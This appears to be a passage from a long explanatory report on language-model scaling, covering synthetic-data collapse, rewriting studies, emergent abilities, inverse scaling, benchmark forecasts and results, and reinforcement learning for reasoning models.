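The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The n-th set makes up 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fit 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. If the training set is all synthetic and keeps growing, the terms are 1/n instead, and their sum has no upper limit.

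| Generation | Replaced | All synthetic, but growing | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 1.645 |

With accumulated data, the error in this setting stays bounded but never falls below that of the first model, so even a hundred generations of synthetic data add no information beyond the first real examples. Accumulation was also less protective for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

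The two teams' results are compatible because they tested different uses of synthetic text. Both saw models degrade when synthetic text replaced all the original text, and both saw little or no harm to language models when some of the original was kept. Shumailov's team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, while Gerstgrasser's team drew continuations at random. Beam search over-represents common text even when the model is perfect, which speeds up the loss of rare cases (*ForTIFAI*, 2025). Gerstgrasser's team also found faster degradation when they adjusted the sampling to favour probable words.

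### How much human text is enough

Later theoretical papers agree that some human text is necessary but differ on how much. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical model of language, that training only on synthetic text always ends in collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic about mixtures, finding that the harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it compares a mixture with the same total amount of real data, which a developer who has run out of human text doesn't have. That developer needs to know whether adding synthetic text is better than adding nothing or repeating old text.

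If the goal is only to keep the error under control, very little real data may be enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, given standard statistical assumptions and enough samples in each generation. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast, though the paper's examples of this are artificial. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that when a model estimates an average and every round brings some new real data, any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually leads to the right answer. But once more than half of each batch is synthetic, progress slows as that share rises, so this guarantee may be of little practical use.

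These results do not give developers a usable minimum ratio of human to synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact minimum as an open question and notes that an earlier bound can become meaningless for distributions with very many dimensions.

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026), an economics preprint, gives a rough measurement from ten generations of retraining on web text, with synthetic shares from 10% to 90%. In its fitted formula, the loss rises by 0.181 × t × ρ² after t generations with a synthetic share of ρ. After ten generations, the rise is 0.02 at a share of 10%, 0.16 at 30% and 1.47 at 90%. The formula implies that the loss keeps rising forever at any synthetic share, which conflicts with the more favourable theorems, but ten generations are too few to show which is right.

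### What developers generate

Developers who use synthetic text deliberately can control what the model writes. The most common method for pre-training is to give a model a web page and ask it to rewrite the page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested many prompts for doing this and used the best to build FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset of web pages rewritten as maths problems with worked solutions, lists of questions and answers, tables, or tutorials. Because the source page supplies the facts, the output is more varied than text the model writes from memory.

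In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate many solutions and keep those that pass a check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a run of the program. Even if only one in five of a model's solutions is correct, nearly all of those that pass the check are correct. The check adds information that the model lacked, which plain resampling does not. It does not help with problems the model never solves, and the solutions kept come disproportionately from easy problems. Reinforcement learning, discussed later, relies on the same kind of check.

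A third use is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from text written by a stronger one. This is a cheap way to make a good small model. It doesn't help the developer of the strongest model, who has no better model to copy, unless a model can learn to surpass the one that wrote its training text.

### Measured gains

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison. It compares web pages, rewritten pages, and "textbooks" that a model wrote from keywords, using over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote each page in a small fixed set up to 32 times. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts,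 Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) fits a scaling law that includes the compute spent on rewriting.

| Study | Human text available | Best synthetic share | Gain over human text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | plentiful | about 30% | same loss 5 to 10 times faster |
| Roberts and colleagues | plentiful | 32% at 10²² FLOP | 7% lower loss |
| Roberts and colleagues | 5 billion tokens | 13% to 71%, rising with compute | lower loss at all four model sizes |
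| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | about 75% | loss of 3.41 instead of 3.55 |

When new human text is plentiful, the best share of rewritten text is around a third. The best share is higher when human text is scarce, because the alternative is to repeat the same pages until the model overfits.

The speed-up that Kang and colleagues found may be overstated, since they compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages and did not count the compute used for rewriting. Rewriting probably helped partly by cleaning up bad text, which a filter could also do. Roberts and colleagues started from pages already selected for educational value, and found that rewriting helped less on another well-filtered collection. In Kang's study, rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one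 with 3 billion, but using a model with 70 billion brought no further gain.

Rewriting each page more times brings diminishing returns. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the gain levelled off at around 32 versions per page, where it was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. By then the rewriting model had produced about 3.7 billion tokens, which helped as much as about 96 million new human-written tokens would have. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document, or inserting explanations between its parts, worked better, and the best method was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much human text. If that gain held for commercial models, it would postpone a shortage by about eight months at the growth rate of 2.4 times a year used earlier. For synthetic mathematics, Roberts and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which the gains levelled off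 near 300 billion tokens.

The compute used for rewriting matters mainly when the model being trained is small. Roberts and colleagues count four operations per token for each parameter of the rewriting model, two to read the source and two to write. Their rewriter had 1.7 billion parameters, so it used 6.8 billion operations per token. That is almost four times the compute needed to train a 300-million-parameter model on that token, but about 5% of the compute needed for their largest model, which had 22 billion parameters. This helps explain why the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in the largest.

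### Surpassing the writer

The 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, with about a tenth of the training compute. The rewriter was still slightly better on average, mostly because of code. Rewriting brought the largest gains in mathematics and code, where the best mixture was eventually all synthetic, although nobody had checked the answers. The rewriter had trained on specialized mathematics and code that the web pages lacked, so this part of the gain looks like distillation.

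To remove that advantage, Roberts and colleagues gave each model a rewriter of its own size, pre-trained on the same 5 billion tokens. They used 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model to teach the rewriter to follow instructions, but gave it no other outside help. Mixing in the rewrites still gave a lower loss than repeating the original text any number of times, at every model size up to 3 billion parameters.

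Rewriting pages can help a model learn even when the rewriter was trained on the same pages and so adds no information about the world. Kim and colleagues compare rewriting to blurring photographs, which also adds no information but is well known to help image models learn. A model leaves much of a text's content unlearned on the first pass, and training on a new version lets it learn more of that content without rewarding memorization of the wording. The benefit should therefore run out once the model has learned what the pages contain.

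Developers have so far avoided model collapse by keeping their human-written text and selecting which model-written text to add. Kim and colleagues list two openly released models, Olmo 3 and Kimi K2, among those whose developers used synthetic text. No one has tested whether this can continue indefinitely without new human text. None of the three scaling studies went beyond a single round of training one model on text written by another. Roberts and colleagues also used only pages collected before 2023, to limit model-written text in their "natural" data. Even a model that rewrote text perfectly could not report events that happened after its sources were written.

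## From lower loss to new abilities: tasks scale was said not to reach

More text, whether people or models wrote it, helps developers lower the loss. Many sceptics accept that the loss will keep falling but doubt that this will bring the abilities people want. Loss is an average, so a small improvement could come from better punctuation, better French or better long division, and it is impossible to tell which from the loss alone.

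### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. Typically, models did no better than guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then a larger one did far better. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

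| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

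The thresholds vary between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed 10²³. Smaller models can also gain an ability if their training data is better.

The last row of the table records a limit predicted by GPT-3's own developers. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test when given one example. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, in which the model reads only from left to right, or its training objective, and they proposed a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the test. Google then scaled PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and this larger pre-training alone raised its score above chance.

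### The effect of the scoring rule

Many of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers, according to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If the correct answer is a single token, the model's probability of giving it is e^(−loss). If the answer has n tokens and the grader accepts it only when all of them are right, the probability is roughly

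e^(−n × loss)

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. The researchers say that the assumption is not strictly true but that the formula still reproduces the published jumps fairly well.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the loss on each step starts at 1.39 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly, but the faster rate keeps the table short.

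| Training compute | Chance of getting one step right | Average wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 25% | 7.5 | 0.0001% |
| 10× | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 100× | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 1,000× | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 10,000× | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |
| 100,000× | 96% | 0.4 | 65% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily from the start. The model in the second row gets twice as many steps right as the first model, but on a test of 100 such problems it would still have about a 91% chance of solving none. A researcher who saw only the final scores would conclude that the first tenfold increase in compute had no effect.

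Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 and its successors, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Using more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models were slightly better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from zero to full. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match grading. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

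Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still close to chance. But they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. Predicting that from the formula requires knowing how many steps a task takes and how errors on one step affect the next. The jump also matters to users, because a program with nine correct lines out of ten may be no more useful than one with five.

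Some sudden jumps in ability still appear when the scoring rule is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at different points in their training on two sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Whether or not emergence is sudden, a smaller model's score of zero is poor evidence that a larger model will fail.

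### How many tasks follow the loss

Even if every jump were a product of scoring, predicting a particular task would remain difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project to see whether scores followed a simple curve:

y = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here y is the score on the task, x measures how well the model predicts a test text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Scores improved this smoothly on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

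The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on a test of common sense. When they measured it on program code, C4 appeared to be the much better training set. On a reading test, the same switch reversed which training set looked better. The same caution applies to OpenAI's losses, which were measured only on code.

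The 39% figure describes one project's models and methods. One test of general knowledge gave an erratic curve in that project and a clean one in another, partly because the two teams offered different numbers of answer choices. Another test appeared to have no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Better experiments might therefore find more regularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same training data and the same loss had matching abilities, even when they differed in size, design or tokenizer. Loss would then be a good guide to ability for a developer whose data stays fixed, but a worse one for comparing models from different developers or years.

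Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how well models can perform with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used scores from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 they tested themselves, most of them with post-training. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve fit this upper boundary well. The table gives their estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP.

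| Test | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Varied hard tasks from BIG-Bench (BBH) | 70% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 56% |
| Hardest contest maths (MATH level 5) | 54% |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 54% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42% |

They then fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of what they expected. In contest maths, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary with the same pre-training compute. Base models already came close to the boundary on the exam questions but fell well short of it in maths and in following instructions. Pre-training thus seems to account for most of a model's performance on knowledge tests, while post-training has improved performance in maths much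 more than on those tests.

These results come mainly from openly released models, and 10²⁴ FLOP is well under a tenth of the compute outsiders estimate for GPT-4. A new training method could raise the boundary for any of the tests, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Forecasting the MATH benchmark

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on several tests, including MATH, a set of contest problems his research group had published. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. Professional forecasters, paid according to their accuracy, predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. The actual result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

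They also underestimated progress on MMLU's exam questions, predicting 57.1% when the actual score was about 68%. Both results were far outside what they had considered likely. A separate group of forecasters, Samotsvety, had predicted the MATH score for 2026, and the 50.3% reached four years earlier was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had thought the original forecasts were aggressive. The original forecasters did overestimate how quickly image classifiers would become more resistant to deliberately altered pictures.

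Google announced the 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the error much smaller. The model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out many solutions to each problem, and Google took the most common final answer. Larger pre-training, specialized text and extra inference compute all contributed, so the result does not show what scale alone would have achieved. Steinhardt's own forecast for the following year was much better, and the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range.

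### What the sceptics predicted

In *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of the methods behind modern AI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that "deep learning may well be approaching a wall". *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists weaknesses he named, including that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, struggled with open-ended inference and could not tell causation from correlation. Marcus described these as weaknesses "thus far" and gave no amount of data or compute at which they would remain, so later successes cannot show that he was wrong about a particular limit.

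In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it cannot give useful advice.

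If the argument is right, more text would not help the octopus, so the argument is a claim about scale. It is less clear whether it predicts failure on any particular test, because a system might answer correctly without grasping meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Many current models also learn from images and, through reinforcement learning, from feedback on whether their answers work. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about what a system trained only on text can do.

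Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay opens with a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who advised in 2016 that we stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. If Marcus's title is read as a prediction that language models would soon stop improving, the MATH result contradicted it less than four months later. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. That limit is untested, since people do not agree on what would count as reaching AGI.

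### Multiplication and other problems with many steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made a more testable claim. It studied problems that require combining many simple steps, including long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero on the largest problems.

They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training set but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions gave the same pattern. Continuing to train long after the model had mastered the training problems, which cost $50,000 for one run, did not help either. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and had not learned the general method. They argued that transformers "could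 be inherently limited" on complex problems of this kind without outside help.

Part of their explanation is that, as in the ten-step example, each step can go wrong, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks rapidly as the number of steps grows. But accumulated errors may not explain the whole failure. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and two five-digit numbers take 25. If GPT-4's errors had been independent and equally likely at each product, its 59% success rate on the smaller problems would have implied about 23% on the larger ones. The fall to near zero suggests that the model was also worse at the individual steps or at combining them, as the pattern-matching account would predict.

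*Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Graf, 2025) tested four models on ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers, giving each model every problem three times.

| Model | Reasoning training | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | no | 2 |
| OpenAI o1 | yes | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 4 |

OpenAI's pair suggests that reasoning training solved the problem, but DeepSeek's pair suggests the opposite. DeepSeek-R1 went over its intermediate steps so much that it missed parts of the solution. V3's 28 correct answers show that a model could do the task without dedicated reasoning training, although the test does not separate the effects of its pre-training from those of its other training.

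Dziri's team had also written that the difficulty "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution". OpenAI went beyond instruction and used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in steps, which overcame the limit for multiplication of this size. The broader claim that accuracy eventually collapses as problems grow is still open, because success at five digits does not show that a model has learned a method for numbers of any length.

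### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some researchers looked for tasks on which scale makes models worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for such tasks, with a $250,000 prize fund. The organizers tested the 99 entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none met the criteria for the first or second prize.

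One winning task added the word "not" to ordinary questions. Small models scored around chance on questions such as what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Larger models could identify a beagle as a dog but failed to account for the "not", so they scored below chance. A still larger model might handle the negation correctly, and scores would then follow a U shape as models grew.

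Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this with PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved steadily on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt removed the remaining negative trends.

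| Task | Typical mistake | Result with later models |
|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | rejects a valid logical argument | GPT-4 nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | picks information it already has | PaLM worse with size, GPT-4 good |
| Redefine | ignores a new definition of a symbol | PaLM worse with size, level after one example |
| Memo Trap | completes a famous quotation despite instructions | GPT-4 worse than every GPT-3 model |

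A model can show a U-shaped trend on a task without solving it. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. The Modus Tollens result is also weaker than it looks, because every correct answer was "Yes", so a model that always gave that answer would get full marks. Asking PaLM to write out its reasoning greatly improved its results on most of the tasks where it still did poorly.

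The prediction that larger models would keep doing worse on the inverse scaling tasks failed in most cases, and for several tasks larger pre-training was enough to reverse the trend. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown both with and without training on human feedback, so the feedback training was not responsible. Memo Trap is the best remaining example of inverse scaling. According to McKenzie and colleagues, larger models rely more on what they learned in pre-training and less on the prompt, a tendency that lower loss on ordinary text may do little to correct.

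### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how one grid in each pair becomes the other. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising more text should help little. By 2026, the best models could solve nearly all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

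ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules and goals the player must discover. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, gives two results for that model.

| Software around GPT-6 Astra | Score |
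|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for all developers | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's context-management features | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. OpenAI's features control what information the model can still see as it plays. Both scores date from the same day, so the extra 37 points came from this software, not a better model. The standard score, which is the one to compare with earlier models, still rose by more than 60 points in six months.

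Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the level exhausted after the model solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first came from the original 50 problems and the second from 43 in a corrected version. Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems for that version, so some early failures may have been due to errors in the test.

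Complete systems have passed the limits these tests were supposed to mark, but the scores neither confirm nor refute the claim that larger pre-training alone would not be enough. The leading systems had reasoning training and used long reasoning during the tests. OpenAI's base models also improved greatly in 2026, and no developer has published results that separate the effect of reasoning from that of better base models.

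### Reliability

A model can score high on a test and still be unreliable on longer work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks can distinguish models at that level.

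Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also calculates a horizon for 80% success. A simple model shows why it is so much shorter. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t / H)

If a system's mistakes were spread evenly over time and its 50% horizon were 12 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. Real models' mistakes are not spread this evenly, so their ratios will differ.

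The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, and under the simple model, a developer whose system can do a task half the time would wait about seven months for 80% reliability and a little over two years for 99%. Unreliability now limits the use of AI systems, but this limit looks temporary if the trend continues.

### Facts, examples and experience

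Factual errors are harder to remove by lowering the loss, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Scale has still helped on TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that GPT-3 tended to answer falsely. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, while the 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher scored more than 20 points above chance. Rare facts remain a problem because they barely affect the average loss.

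One of the weaknesses Marcus listed in 2018 was difficulty learning from few examples, and pre-training still needs far more language than a person does. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 7 billion words in 80 years. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,700 times as much text. Once trained, however, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and the ARC-AGI scores are strong evidence that this ability has improved. The remaining weakness is therefore mainly in how models acquire general knowledge.

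A model's parameters do not change when it learns something from a prompt, so the lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless surrounding software saves it and shows it to the model again. Employees, by contrast, improve over months in a job. Developers can get round part of this limit with better notes and memory, as the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests. Larger pre-training does not address the limit, because pre-training happens before the model is put to use.

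### LeCun and Marcus in 2026

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still rejects the whole approach. In September 2026, the French publication Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That month, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't claim it was AGI either, despite the model's score of 99.9%.

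Language models now solve puzzles designed to require learning and mathematics problems designed to require research skill, which few people expected in 2022. The objection that critics keep changing the goal works against anyone who said that models would fail those tests. It is weaker against LeCun and Marcus, whose goal no test so far defines, although their position is also hard to refute until they name a task that would change their minds.

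Marcus was arguably also partly right. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, he compares language models to fast, automatic thinking and recommends combining them with the deliberate reasoning of older AI methods, though he doubts that this would be enough. Systems that write out long chains of reasoning and run programs to check their work have moved in that direction. But their developers trained the same kind of network to reason instead of adding a separate set of rules. Their success therefore supports his view that prediction alone was not enough, while weakening the case that neural networks needed a different kind of machinery to reason.

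## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024, two months before the reports that pre-training had stalled, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Other developers soon adopted the method, and it accounts for much of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, while the losses of the company's base models barely changed.

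### Attempt, check, reward, update

The training needs a collection of problems with known answers and a model that can already solve some of them. The model writes several attempts at each problem, picking tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. A program then compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

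A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. But if all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on exactly the problems where the model most needs a new approach.

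The reward applies to the whole attempt and does not show which steps were good. But habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach appear more often in successful attempts, so over many attempts the updates make them more common.

### Spending more compute on each answer

A transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes. Writing down intermediate results lets it do more computation on a hard problem, because it can use everything it has written so far to choose the next token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens instead of 300 uses more than 30 times the inference compute.

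*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) separates two effects of reinforcement learning on the first reasoning models. It raised their scores even at the same reasoning length. It also let them make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which produced most of the gain. Ord estimates that the new training added only about 1% to the cost of training the model. The longer answers made each use about 30 times as expensive.

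When OpenAI released o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could read the ratios from the spacing. The last row comes from a later graph, which used another version of the contest.

| What OpenAI increased | Factor | AIME score | Gain per tenfold increase |
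|---|---|---|---|
| o1's inference compute | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| o1's reinforcement learning | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16 points |
| Reinforcement learning, early o1 to final o3 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15 points |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar pattern for its R1 model in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), R1's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its training steps. Epoch estimated that the reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. It took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or around 20% of the pre-training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Both figures suggest that DeepSeek got a large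 improvement with much less compute than it would need to pre-train a new base model.

### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line on these graphs cannot continue, since no score can exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

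The study used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team measured progress on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

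These extrapolations cover a two- to threefold range of compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a 10,000-fold range. The scale is also small by commercial standards. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips, which supplies 100,000 chip-hours in half an hour, though the chips are a different type. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an S-curve and a straight line against compute and found that how reliable each was varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

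The S-curve flattens much sooner than a power law in loss. The table uses a B of 2, close to the value Khatri's team fitted for its best method, and a loss exponent of 0.05.

| Compute | S-curve: possible gain still missing | Power law: reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 99% | 100% |
| C_mid | 50% | 89% |
| 10 × C_mid | 1% | 79% |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.01% | 71% |

Past ten times C_mid, more of the same training adds almost no accuracy, while a base model's loss would still be falling as slowly as before. Part of the difference arises because accuracy on any fixed set of problems must level off at or below 100%, even if the model could go on to learn harder ones.

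Khatri's ceiling was only 61%, however, so there were still problems left to solve. In one set of experiments, doing the last step of the model's calculation in higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing 32,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Some methods that led at small scale fell behind at larger scale. A flattening curve in reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the limit of one training method, like the false limits that Baidu's researchers removed in 2017 by adjusting their training settings.

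### How little one long attempt teaches

Ord expects a deeper problem, which he describes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model learns from every token. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but most tokens are partly predictable, and Ord estimates that each provides about 3 useful bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes thousands of tokens and then receives a single verdict of right or wrong. That verdict provides at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits on average when it succeeds 99% of the time.

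| Training | Bits per token | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | about 3 | |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 tokens per attempt | at most 0.0001 | 30,000 times less |
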